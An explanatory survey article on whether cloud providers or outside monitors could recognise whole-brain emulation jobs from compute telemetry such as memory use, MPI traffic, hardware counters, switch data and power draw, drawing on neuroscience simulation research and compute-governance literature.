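# Detecting brain emulation workloads from compute usage patterns

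## Brain emulation as a computing job

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which should then behave much as the original did. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. A human emulation would run on many computers at once, and it would leave traces such as the memory it occupies, the electricity it draws, the messages that pass between its machines and the software it needs. A cloud company or an outside monitor might be able to recognise an emulation from these traces without reading the data inside it, but nobody appears to have published a detector that does this. Any assessment of whether it is possible has to rely on measurements of existing brain simulations and on detectors for other kinds of computing, such as cryptocurrency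 mining.

### Emulation and simulation

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means mimicking one machine on another by reproducing its low-level functions. They defined a simulation as mimicking outward results and an emulation as mimicking the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. They argued that emulating a brain requires little understanding of it. Its behaviour should follow from a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, even if nobody can explain why a piece of cortex has the shape it does.

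*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's voice. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

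"Neural simulation" is the wider term for any program that computes the activity of model neurons, whether or not it copies a particular brain. Every emulation would be a neural simulation, but few neural simulations would be emulations. The distinction matters for detection because the two could run much the same code. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, a model counts as an individual emulation only if its activity resembles one brain more than any other and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. A model could show the full range of normal human behaviour without meeting this standard.

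### How much detail

The computing power an emulation would need depends on how finely the model has to divide the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules, and estimated the computing demands of most of them for a human brain running in real time. The levels below are the most relevant here, with one extreme included for comparison.

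| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ |
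| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In a spiking network, simulated neurons communicate through brief, discrete events called spikes, as most real neurons do. The memory figure for level 4 comes from 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each. The processing figure is less reliable, because with 10 operations per connection and a thousand time steps per second, the factors that Sandberg and Bostrom list multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the total they print. This discrepancy gives a fair idea of how rough all of these numbers are.

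In these rough estimates, memory grows by a quarter between levels 4 and 5, while arithmetic grows by a factor of ten thousand. So no single ratio of memory to computation marks an emulation. The ratio depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which is still an open scientific question. It also depends on speed, because a model running a hundred times slower than real time needs a hundredth of the operations per second but still has to keep the whole brain in memory.

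Brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which fine detail stops affecting what happens above. Digital logic works this way, since a program runs the same whatever the exact currents in the chip. They concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. An informal poll at their 2007 workshop put the level of detail needed at 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that early attempts might need levels 8 or 9, which track the states and locations of protein complexes. John Fiala, who proposed the original ladder of levels, thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute would probably take level 6 or finer.

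A poll of a small workshop is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary biological details among the central unresolved questions. Their newer estimates for a mouse brain are 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total, and around 10¹⁴ operations per second. One top-end graphics processor (GPU) from 2025 could perform that many operations, but holding the model in memory would take four to seven of them.

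### What has run so far

Fruit fly models come closest to copying an actual brain. Researchers have complete wiring maps of adult fly brains, traced synapse by synapse, a synapse being the contact through which one neuron signals to another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe whole-brain fly models that correctly predict neural responses and the workings of circuits for feeding and grooming. These models fit on a single GPU. However, brain models in general still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond.

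The leading simulation of a mammal brain models neurons in detail but covers only the cortex. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented this simulation of an entire mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Each neuron consisted of hundreds of interacting compartments, which puts the model at about level 5. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire (2025) that computing one second of cortical activity took no more than 32 seconds. This is a real-time factor (the ratio of computing time to biological time) of at most 32. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, and it has no plasticity, meaning that its connections never change with experience. Arkhipov said that getting the simulation to run proves the computing is feasible but leaves open whether the biology is right.

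*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It also cites a 2024 run on 14,012 GPUs with the same number of neurons and roughly half as many synapses.

| Model | Size | Neurons and wiring | Computing time per biological second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, several models | About 140,000 neurons | Wiring from scanned flies | Varies by model | Zanichelli and colleagues |
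| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Detailed neurons; wiring from databases | Up to 32 seconds | GeekWire |
| Human-scale network on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | Simple neurons; wiring drawn at random within limits set by brain imaging | Not reported | Feng and colleagues |

None of these is an emulation of a person, and the human-scale run is further from one than its size suggests. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each a share of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI scan that picks up the brain's long-range fibres, to set how likely a neuron in one block was to connect to a neuron in another. They drew the strengths and delays of the connections at random. If a person's memories depend on which particular synapses are strong,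 this model contains no memories. The only behaviour they show is the firing of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epileptic" settings. The run is a real feat of computing, but it also means that a monitor can't identify a copy of a human brain from the size of the job alone.

Other projects could cause the same confusion. Futurism reported on a plan to run a spiking network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, on the European supercomputer JUPITER. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a predictive model of the human brain from scanner recordings of people watching, listening and remembering. These scanners cannot distinguish individual neurons, so even a model that predicts well will not be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

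The data for a human emulation do not exist. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

### Why anyone would look for one

The case for detecting brain emulations rests mainly on welfare. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argues that emulated animals have uncertain moral status and proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. He put it more plainly in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, saying it would perhaps be best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental processes as whatever it emulates. The reasoning is roughly that a successful emulation has the same internal causal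 structure as the original brain, and pain in animals, whatever it is, depends on what the brain does. We have no test that would show the emulation lacks pain. So when deciding what one may do to an emulated mouse, one should treat it somewhat like a mouse.

The argument depends on whether the same mental state can exist in different physical materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue will reject it. Experiments on behaviour will not settle the dispute because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, an emulation could do a human job well without anyone having to assume anything about its inner life. But Sandberg's principle is a precaution, so it requires only that multiple realizability could plausibly be true. The argument also weakens as the model becomes less like the original, so it applies much less to a network with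 randomly drawn wiring than to a faithful copy of one mouse's brain.

Copying makes the worry larger. Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that people could run an emulation several times over, stop it, delete it and restore it from backup. Samuelsson (2019) argues that the number of animals anyone could torture is limited, whereas artificial minds might multiply without limit, perhaps as easily as we copy and paste text. A human brain emulation would be harder to copy than text. At Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, a single copy is 8,000 terabytes and would take about a week to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The comparison is much more accurate for a fly, or even a mouse.

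An animal laboratory has cages, feed deliveries and an inspector who can walk in, but a job on rented servers has none of these, so outsiders might not notice an emulation. The operator's own account may not be reliable either. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, training an emulation called Emma, and argues that the company's incentive is to prevent the appearance that Emma is suffering rather than the suffering itself. Emma would also spend much of her training in brain states outside the normal human range, where even honest monitoring of her mind might fail. These problems don't make outside detection possible, but they explain why someone might want a method that doesn't rely on the operator's word, even one that could only find candidate jobs and could never tell whether any of them involved a conscious mind.

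### One simulation cycle

A brain emulation job at the level of spiking networks would run a short loop, the simulation cycle, over and over. A network of four neurons is enough to show how the cycle works.

In a small example, neurons A and B run on one processor and C and D on another. Each neuron is modelled as a single number, its voltage, which leaks away by a tenth every millisecond and jumps when a signal arrives. When the voltage reaches 10, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets to zero. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and CerebroSim uses a version of it. A connects to B with strength 4 and a delay of 2 milliseconds, and to C with strength 6 and a delay of 3 milliseconds. D connects to B with a delay of 2 milliseconds.

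1. Update. Each processor advances its own neurons through milliseconds 1 and 2, ignoring the other processor. Suppose A reaches 10 in millisecond 1 and fires.
2. Collect. The first processor writes a short note in a buffer: neuron A, millisecond 1. The second processor has nothing to write.
3. Exchange. The processors swap buffers. On a supercomputer this step usually goes through MPI, the standard library by which the processes of one job pass messages to each other.
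4. Deliver. Each processor looks up A in its own table of connections. The first finds B and schedules a jump of 4 for millisecond 3. The second finds C and schedules a jump of 6 for millisecond 4.

The loop then repeats for milliseconds 3 and 4. Suppose C is at 5 when millisecond 4 begins. It leaks to 4.5, receives 6, reaches 10.5 and fires, so the second processor now has a spike to send.

The processors exchange spikes every two milliseconds because a signal from D takes two milliseconds to reach B. If D had fired in millisecond 1, its signal would have been due at B in millisecond 3. If the processors had run for three milliseconds before swapping buffers, the first processor would already have computed B's third millisecond without that signal. The shortest delay between neurons on different processors is called the minimum delay, and it limits how long the processors can run without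 exchanging spikes.

A brain-sized network runs the same loop, but the bookkeeping is harder. Most neurons are silent in most steps, so the messages are small and irregular. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery as the awkward part, because each spike goes to a few thousand synapses whose target neurons are scattered across memory, and each synapse needs only a little arithmetic. Delivery is therefore memory-bound, meaning that it is limited by how fast data can be fetched, and a faster processor would mostly be waiting for data.

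Besides running this loop, an emulation would have to change its synapses as it learned, so delivery would also mean rewriting connection strengths. It would also need a body and surroundings, even if simple ones. A separate program would simulate these, sending the emulation sights and sounds and turning its motor signals into movement. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about a hundred trillion operations per second for a detailed body and several hundred trillion for a convincing environment. Together these are no more than about a thousandth of their level 4 figure for the brain, so they would add little to the total, but the steady exchange of data between the two programs might be noticeable.

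### What the monitor has to work with

An outside observer can have access to telemetry, which consists of readings of a machine's state, such as power and memory use, that the operator collects while a job runs. Telemetry does not include the simulated voltages. The resource signature of a kind of workload is the pattern it leaves in memory use, processor counters, network traffic, power and timing. A detector compares an unknown job's telemetry with the signature it is looking for and flags the job if the match is close enough.

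Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of target workloads that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other workloads that it flags. If a test includes 50 target workloads and the detector flags 45, the detection rate is 90 per cent. If the test also includes 10,000 other workloads and the detector flags 100 of them, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent. Loosening the detector's matching criteria generally raises both rates.

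Neither number can be interpreted until someone decides which jobs count as targets, and that is hard to do for emulations. NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking networks, is ordinary scientific software. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* announced that NEST's code is now part of SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of programs for comparing processors. An engineer who runs that suite on a new chip is running neural simulation code, and whether a flag on that machine is a hit or a false alarm depends on what the detector is for.

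## Deciding what the detector must recognise

Someone building a detector for brain emulations could aim it at any of four targets, which get harder to recognise going down the list.

- Any neural simulation. An engineer benchmarking a chip with NEST's code would count as a hit.
- A large neural simulation, with a billion neurons or more, say. The benchmark no longer counts, but the human-scale run on LineShine does.
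- A copy of a particular scanned brain. LineShine drops out, because nobody scanned the synapses it simulates, and the fruit fly models come in.
- A simulation whose subject has welfare, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it. Nobody can say for certain whether any existing program belongs here.

The evidence for a neural simulation is fairly direct. The machine may have a simulator installed, and the simulation cycle should produce a repeating pattern in the processor and network readings. Developers could also test a detector for these simulations properly, because they can run as many known simulations as they like. The cortical microcircuit, a model of all the neurons and synapses under a square millimetre of cortex, has become the field's standard benchmark. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of the many groups that have run it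 on ordinary processors, graphics cards and custom chips.

A monitor can judge a job's size by the memory it occupies and the number of machines it uses. Many large jobs have nothing to do with brains, so the monitor would have to combine size with some sign of a simulation cycle. The bigger problem is that a brain copy can be small. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted a scanned fly brain onto 12 chips that Intel designed for spiking networks. They note that the fly's wiring has fewer neurons and synapses than many artificial neural networks in everyday use. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran a fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, on one low-cost reprogrammable chip, usually a little faster than real time. A detector with a high size threshold would miss every complete brain copied so far.

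"Copy" also needs a definition. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's connections on a scale that runs from random wiring, through statistical rules, to a complete connectome, a map of every neuron and its verified connections. They treat faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match the real brain, as a separate measurement. Ye's fly model, for example, takes its wiring from a scanned animal, but its synapses never change, all its signals take the same 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and Ye tested it on classifying pictures of handwritten digits.

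A model can also be fitted to one person without being a copy of their brain. 张 (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* ("Nearly 7,000 'digital twin brains' built"), describes models of 6,986 people. Researchers adjusted each model until its simulated brain scan resembled a real scan of that person at rest. Each twin consists of 90 connected brain regions, with no individual neurons. A sensible minimum for a copy is that the model takes its neuron-to-neuron wiring from one scanned brain, which Ye's fly does and the twins do not.

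### Two networks with the same trace

Suppose a cloud provider hosts two jobs. One runs a scanned brain. The other runs a network made by shuffling that brain's connections, so it has the same number of neurons and synapses, and it happens to fire at the same rate. Only the first job is a copy of the brain. Could the provider tell the two apart from telemetry?

Probably not. Senk and colleagues count a simulation's work in synaptic events, one for each time a spike arrives at a synapse:

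synaptic events per second = neurons × outgoing connections per neuron × spikes per neuron per second

In the cortical microcircuit, a neuron has about 3,900 outgoing connections and fires about three times a second. Ten seconds of activity produces roughly 2.5 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. The formula doesn't depend on which neuron connects to which, or how strongly. So the provider's two jobs would fetch about the same amount of data, exchange about the same number of spikes and, on the same hardware and software, draw about the same power.

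An experiment on synaptic weights (the strengths of connections) supports part of this argument. In *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks Are Robust Against Low Synaptic Weight*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) tested how precisely a simulator has to store these weights. They simulated 15 minutes of activity in the cortical microcircuit, which has almost 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The original model draws each weight from one of three bell curves. They repeated the simulation with every weight replaced by the average of its curve.

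Individual neurons then fired at different times, but the distributions of firing rates, firing regularity and correlations between neurons changed no more than they do between two random versions of the original model. Senk and colleagues conclude that reproducing the benchmark's activity statistics doesn't require individual weights. Telemetry is much coarser than these statistics, so it presumably wouldn't show the change either.

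This is only partial support, because the weights were random and held no memories that averaging could destroy. They also varied fairly little, with a standard deviation one tenth of the average. In the fly brain that Wang and colleagues used, the weights range from −2,405 to 1,897, though most are smaller than 100 in magnitude. Dasbach and colleagues' theory implies that a single average is not enough when weights vary that widely. Averaging also failed when they gave every neuron in a population the same number of inputs. The weights were then the main difference between neurons, so the firing rates became more alike once the weights were averaged. None of the networks could learn, and nobody recorded their resource signatures for comparison.

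Ye's fly simulation, which uses wiring from a real animal, gave a similar result. To save memory, Ye reduced each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24. Only 42 per cent of the spikes then matched exactly, but activity across the whole population still correlated with the original at 0.99 or better. A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 63 per cent of the spikes, which telemetry might well detect. A monitor has little chance of detecting a change unless the change alters the amount or timing of activity across many neurons.

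Telemetry misses details that can greatly affect what a network does. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of a scanned fly brain. With the correct weights, this activated a motor neuron for feeding in every run. When they shuffled the weights, keeping the same overall distribution, the motor neuron activated in 1 run out of 100.

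Shiu and colleagues didn't measure memory use or power. Their model is silent until someone stimulates it, so the shuffled version may have produced fewer spikes in total. The two versions' traces would match only if their firing rates did. But to exploit a difference in firing, a monitor would have to know how active the unshuffled model should be under the same stimulus, and an outsider who has never seen the job before wouldn't know that.

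The same difficulty applies to the human-scale network that Feng and colleagues ran. Replacing its random wiring with a real person's would not change the number of synaptic events if the simple neurons, the number of synapses and the firing rates stayed the same.

### Where the wiring comes from

The main reply to this argument is that a random network and a copied brain get their wiring in different ways. CerebroSim can run without storing its synapses. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. When a neuron fires, the program derives a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other details, then uses it to generate the neuron's targets, weights and delays. This saves a great deal of memory, because the program can discard these values after use and regenerate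 them the next time the neuron fires.

A scanned brain's wiring can't be regenerated this way, because growth and experience shaped it and nobody has a seed that would reproduce it. Ye notes that procedural wiring reduces storage, but a connectome needs explicit storage for every connection. Wang and colleagues started with database files listing the connected pairs of neurons, and converted them into tables for the simulator to load. A job running a copied brain has to read the wiring from somewhere when it starts and then keep it in memory, and both should leave marks.

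The clue is weak evidence, mainly because ordinary simulations often store their wiring too. Dasbach and colleagues note that synapses take up most of the memory NEST uses, even when the network is random. Any network that learns has to store its weights, wherever they came from, because the seed can't reproduce a weight that has changed. A trained AI model also starts by loading a large file of weights. For a small brain, the file is also small. Ye's fly has 25.6 million connections, and their 18-bit weights take up about 58 megabytes.

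The clue works better for ruling jobs out. If a job has the spike traffic of billions of neurons but far too little memory to list their connections, it must be regenerating its wiring, so it isn't a neuron-by-neuron copy of a scanned brain. This could clear a run like the one on LineShine. The monitor would need an independent estimate of how many connections the network has, and would have to allow for compression. Wang and colleagues found that many of a fly neuron's inputs have identical weights and can share an entry. This cut the largest number of entries for any one neuron from 10,356 to 165, but it works only if the weights never change.

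Uneven memory use might be a second clue to a scanned brain, though not a reliable one. Real wiring is very uneven. Most neurons in Wang and colleagues' fly have a modest number of connections, but a few have thousands. If engineers put the same number of neurons on every processor core, the cores holding the heavily connected neurons run out of memory while most of the others have plenty to spare. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking connections into account when they divided up the neurons, which made memory use fairly even. Anyone who cares about efficiency would do something similar. Uneven memory use also wouldn't prove that a network was copied from a brain, since a programmer can give a random network the same spread of connections.

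### Why telemetry cannot settle questions of welfare

Checking whether an emulation is a good copy of a person would take very different evidence. Linssen and Koene (2025), both of the Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate-Independent Minds, propose tests for this in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They assume for the sake of argument that emulation will succeed. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to the original person's.

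Some of the tests examine how often neurons spike, how irregularly, how much in step with each other, and how the network responds to stimulation. Others resemble the tests a psychologist would give a patient. The emulation might have to redraw a complicated figure from memory, name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green, or recall something that only the original person would remember. The aim is to match the original person rather than to score highly, so if that person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

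All of these tests require access to the contents of the job, because someone has to record the emulation's spikes or its answers to questions, and telemetry contains neither. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They also point out that there is no agreement on the moral status of an upload, or on which mental capacity would confer it. People could therefore still dispute whether an emulation with a perfect score is able to suffer.

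Nobody could calculate a detection rate for welfare, because nobody can confidently identify even one job that belongs to the target class. A developer could train a program to output a "welfare score", but could not check whether the score was accurate.

Once someone has established by other means that a job is an emulation, telemetry might still help to show how much is at stake. If the real-time factor is 32 and the job has been running for 32 days, the model has covered one day of biological time. Ten such copies would have covered ten days in total. Telemetry would not show whether any of those days was pleasant or miserable, because that depends on the contents of the emulation.

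### Who is running the job

How useful all these clues are depends heavily on how the operator behaves. An open operator describes the job voluntarily, as Feng and colleagues did when they published their machine, their model and the source of their wiring. A monitor can ask such an operator whether the wiring came from a scanned brain, and use telemetry to check that the rest of the description is plausible. Linssen and Koene imagine companies competing to run emulations at different prices, speeds and levels of fidelity, and such companies would have good reason to advertise.

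An indifferent user neither announces the job nor conceals it. A laboratory might rent servers and start a standard simulator under a meaningless job name without ever thinking about monitoring. A detector would probably be most useful in this case, because the evidence is intact and nobody has said what the job is.

A tenant is a customer who runs software on hardware that a cloud provider controls. A tenant who wants to hide a brain emulation can rename the simulator and alter how the program behaves, but can't ordinarily tamper with the provider's power meters or network counters. The provider still has some evidence, though it may be hard to interpret.

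An owner can hide emulations much more easily, because the owner controls both the machines and the readings from them. Outsiders would have to inspect the site or monitor it from a distance, for example through its electricity supply. The owner might even be the emulated person. Linssen and Koene suggest that the law might give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, much as we own our bodies. They also warn that outsiders with access to an emulation could read its memories fairly easily, so an emulated person might hide simply for privacy.

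Emulations of larger brains are also harder to hide. The LineShine run used 18,432 computing nodes, which are hard to buy, power and house without anyone noticing. Ye's fly emulation needs only one circuit board, so monitoring data centres would not detect it.

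## Choosing where to measure

Someone looking for brain emulations on rented servers can measure at several points, from the software on the machine to the customer's bill. Measurements taken closer to the software are more specific, but the customer can usually tamper with them more easily.

Cloud providers already hold a good deal of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers in 2023 and 2024. Providers know who pays, which hardware each customer orders and how long the customer uses it. They record power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some also record how busy the processors and memory are. They don't normally look at customers' code or data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that regulators could use billing and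 usage records now, but bases this largely on Heim et al. Outsiders' knowledge of everyday practice therefore still depends heavily on those six interviews.

### Software and files

Many neuroscientists use one of a few established simulators, and each leaves recognisable names on a machine.

- NEST usually appears as a Python module called "nest".
- NEURON handles neurons divided into many compartments. Its users describe ion channels in files ending in ".mod" and compile them into a library with "nrnmech" in its name.
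- Arbor does similar work, and its developers built it for supercomputers and GPUs.
- GeNN turns the description of a network into GPU code, so it leaves newly generated source files on the disk.
- Brian lets users write their neurons as equations in Python. Shiu and colleagues used it for their fly model.

Data files can be equally informative. NeuroML is a standard text format for describing neurons and networks, SWC files record the branching shape of a single neuron, and SONATA is a format for large networks that stores long lists of connections. A machine might also have downloaded wiring data from a public project such as FlyWire, which covers the adult fly brain, or MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Such a download is the only software evidence that bears directly on whether a job copies a scanned brain, but it is only a hint, because biologists download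 the same data to study it without simulating anything. Someone could also hide the download by fetching the data on a laptop and uploading it under another name. A scan of a particular person would presumably never appear on a public site.

Many users run simulators from container images, which package a program with everything it needs. The NEST developers publish ready-made images. Each image has a digest, a number computed from its contents, so renaming the image doesn't change the digest. A provider that stores its customers' images could therefore compare digests to find copies of the published NEST images, even if customers had renamed them. But changing even one file produces a new digest.

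Checking for these names takes almost no effort. On a supercomputer run by a research centre, the staff control the operating system and can list the running programs once a minute or read the script that started each job. A match is usually correct. A program that loads NEST and runs for a week is almost certainly simulating neurons, although a copy of NEST that is installed but not running is only weak evidence of this.

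Measuring is harder in a commercial cloud. According to Heim and colleagues, providers will access customer data without permission only to keep the system healthy or when the law compels them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers automated monitoring of selected customers' activity, with technical protections for privacy, but expresses doubt that it would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required. A provider could probably check the images in its own storage more easily than search a customer's running machine.

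The deeper weakness is that names are easy to change. Peisert (2010), in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, asked how the staff of a supercomputer can tell what is actually running on it. He pointed out that users can rename programs and that a program's libraries give only limited insight into what it does. NEST uses the MPI library, for example, but so do weather models. Peisert split his question into three narrower ones:

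1. Does the job resemble what this user normally runs?
2. Does it resemble what the user applied for computing time to do?
3. Does it resemble something the machine should not be used for?

For brain emulations, the second version looks most practical on a research machine. If a group has applied for time to study turbulence but its jobs behave like simulations of spiking networks, the staff can ask why. The third version needs examples of the forbidden computation, which for now would have to be ordinary neural simulations.

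A user can also avoid the specialist simulators. A small spiking network takes only a few lines in PyTorch, a general machine-learning framework, and the code delivers spikes by multiplying them by a table of connection strengths. On disk, such a job looks like any of the thousands of AI jobs that use PyTorch. Users can also simulate detailed neurons with the Jaxley package, which uses JAX, another machine-learning framework.

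The biggest projects may not use a familiar simulator either. Feng and colleagues wrote CerebroSim for their human-scale run, so a watch list of the five simulators above would have missed that run. Software evidence should work well on a laboratory that has never thought about monitoring, but a monitor learns very little from a search that finds no known simulator.

### System calls and message logs

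A program has to make a system call to the operating system for anything it cannot do alone, such as opening a file or reserving memory. A log of these calls could show a job reading a large file when it starts and reserving a lot of memory soon afterwards, as a brain emulation would have to do.

After that, the log may show little of the simulation cycle, which is the most distinctive part of the job. Peisert notes that most intrusion detectors watch network packets or system-level events, because attackers do most of their damage through system calls. A brain simulation is not an attack, and its processors can update neurons for hours while making few system calls. On fast supercomputer networks, its messages usually go straight from the program to the network hardware.

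A system-call log captures every event, so it has no fixed sampling rate. Logging slows the program by an amount that depends on the tool and on how many calls the program makes. Some older tools pause the program at every call, while newer ones filter events inside the operating system and slow it much less. On a rented virtual machine, the tenant controls the operating system, so a provider would normally need the tenant to install the logger. A tenant with full control of the machine could switch the logger off or feed it false entries.

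Logs of MPI calls are more promising, because MPI is the usual way to exchange spikes. Peisert used the performance tool IPM, which can record these calls at five levels of detail. At the most detailed level, it keeps every call in order, with the processors' clocks aligned as closely as possible. At the least detailed, it keeps only the names of the calls, how often the program made them and how many bytes it sent. More detailed logging slows the job more, but supercomputer centres often collect the less detailed logs anyway, with negligible effect on speed.

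Even the lightest log, which records totals but not timing, might be useful. If a simulation covers 100 seconds of biological time and its processes exchange spikes every 2 milliseconds, the log would show about 50,000 exchanges per process. This works only if the centre controls the logging and the job uses the standard MPI library. A tenant can bring a different version of MPI or write its own message-passing code.

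### Processor and graphics-chip counters

Processors and GPUs contain circuits that count their own activity. These counts are much less specific than a program's name, but renaming the program doesn't change them because they reflect what the hardware is doing.

GPU readings can be collected without measurably slowing the workload. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did this by reading nine values once a second from NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip was. They contrast this with a monitoring scheme that relies on a profiler, a tool programmers use to examine their code in detail. The profiler added between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

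One reading a second is too slow to pick out individual simulation cycles. If the processors exchange spikes every 2 milliseconds of biological time and the real-time factor is 32, each cycle takes 64 milliseconds of computing time, so each reading combines about 16 cycles. The monitor would need a reading at least every 32 milliseconds to follow the cycles, or every millisecond if the emulation ran in real time. Slower readings can still show how much memory the job holds and how steadily it runs.

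Providers don't usually apply some useful counters to individual customers. For example, Heim and colleagues list counts of operations at each level of numerical precision, which can separate AI from most scientific computing because AI programs tend to use less precise numbers. They say that a provider wanting to collect these counts would have to explain this clearly in its terms of service.

Who controls the counters depends on the rental arrangement. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls ordinary programs but not the provider's operating system or hardware. That assumption somewhat favors the monitor. When a provider assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the software that reports these values usually runs inside that machine, where the tenant may have full control. On "bare-metal" services, the tenant runs all the software on the server, and Heim and colleagues say that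 providers would find it difficult to collect processor readings there. *Detecting the Invisible* (Qasim, 2025) gives an example from Chameleon, a research cloud with more than 13,000 users. The researchers collected readings from the cloud's own management services every 15 seconds, but isolation rules prevented them from collecting any from tenants' machines.

An owner has even more freedom and can alter the software to report false values. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already counts arithmetic operations and memory accesses, but its engineers built those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by an owner. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring an owner would require hardware that prevents anyone from disabling, changing or faking the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to be in enough chips.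 *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that might still reveal activity when the monitor can trust neither the GPU nor its host computer.

### Network switches

Large emulations would have to send spikes between machines, and in a cloud those messages pass through the provider's switches. A switch can record how many bytes each machine sends and where they go. Encryption hides the contents of the messages but not their volume or timing.

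Providers typically read a switch's running totals every few seconds or minutes. This doesn't slow the job, but it is far too infrequent to distinguish one simulation cycle from the next. They can measure more finely, for instance by copying a small sample of packets. Following all the traffic is harder. In 2010, Peisert considered it extremely difficult or impossible to monitor supercomputer networks in real time without affecting performance. Equipment has improved since then, but the networks have also become much faster.

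The main advantage of measuring at switches is that tenants don't control them. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider keeps control of the network even on bare-metal services. A tenant can still change the traffic, but Heim and colleagues expect this to make large AI jobs substantially less efficient. An emulation that exchanges spikes constantly would probably suffer a similar loss of efficiency.

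A network switch records nothing about a job that fits inside one server, because GPUs in the same machine exchange messages over internal links. Switch data would therefore miss the fly models, and possibly a mouse brain emulation, if Zanichelli and colleagues are right that four to seven GPUs could hold one.

### Electricity

A probe on a server's circuit board can measure the current flowing to its chips without slowing the job down. It can take thousands of readings a second, enough to follow a simulation cycle if the power changes between stages. This kind of signal can carry a lot of detail. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network it was running.

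Probes are difficult to use because someone has to open the servers, fit one to each board and store the readings. A provider could do this on a suspicious machine, but searching a whole data centre this way would be expensive. The tenant can't reach the probe and could change its readings only by changing how much power the job uses, though the owner could tamper with the probe itself.

Outside measurements can also show whether the chip's own readings can be trusted. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that a desktop computer's GPU reported with readings from an ordinary smart plug across 49 workloads. An inspector could make a similar comparison at a data centre, and would need an explanation if the chips reported far less power than the cables delivered.

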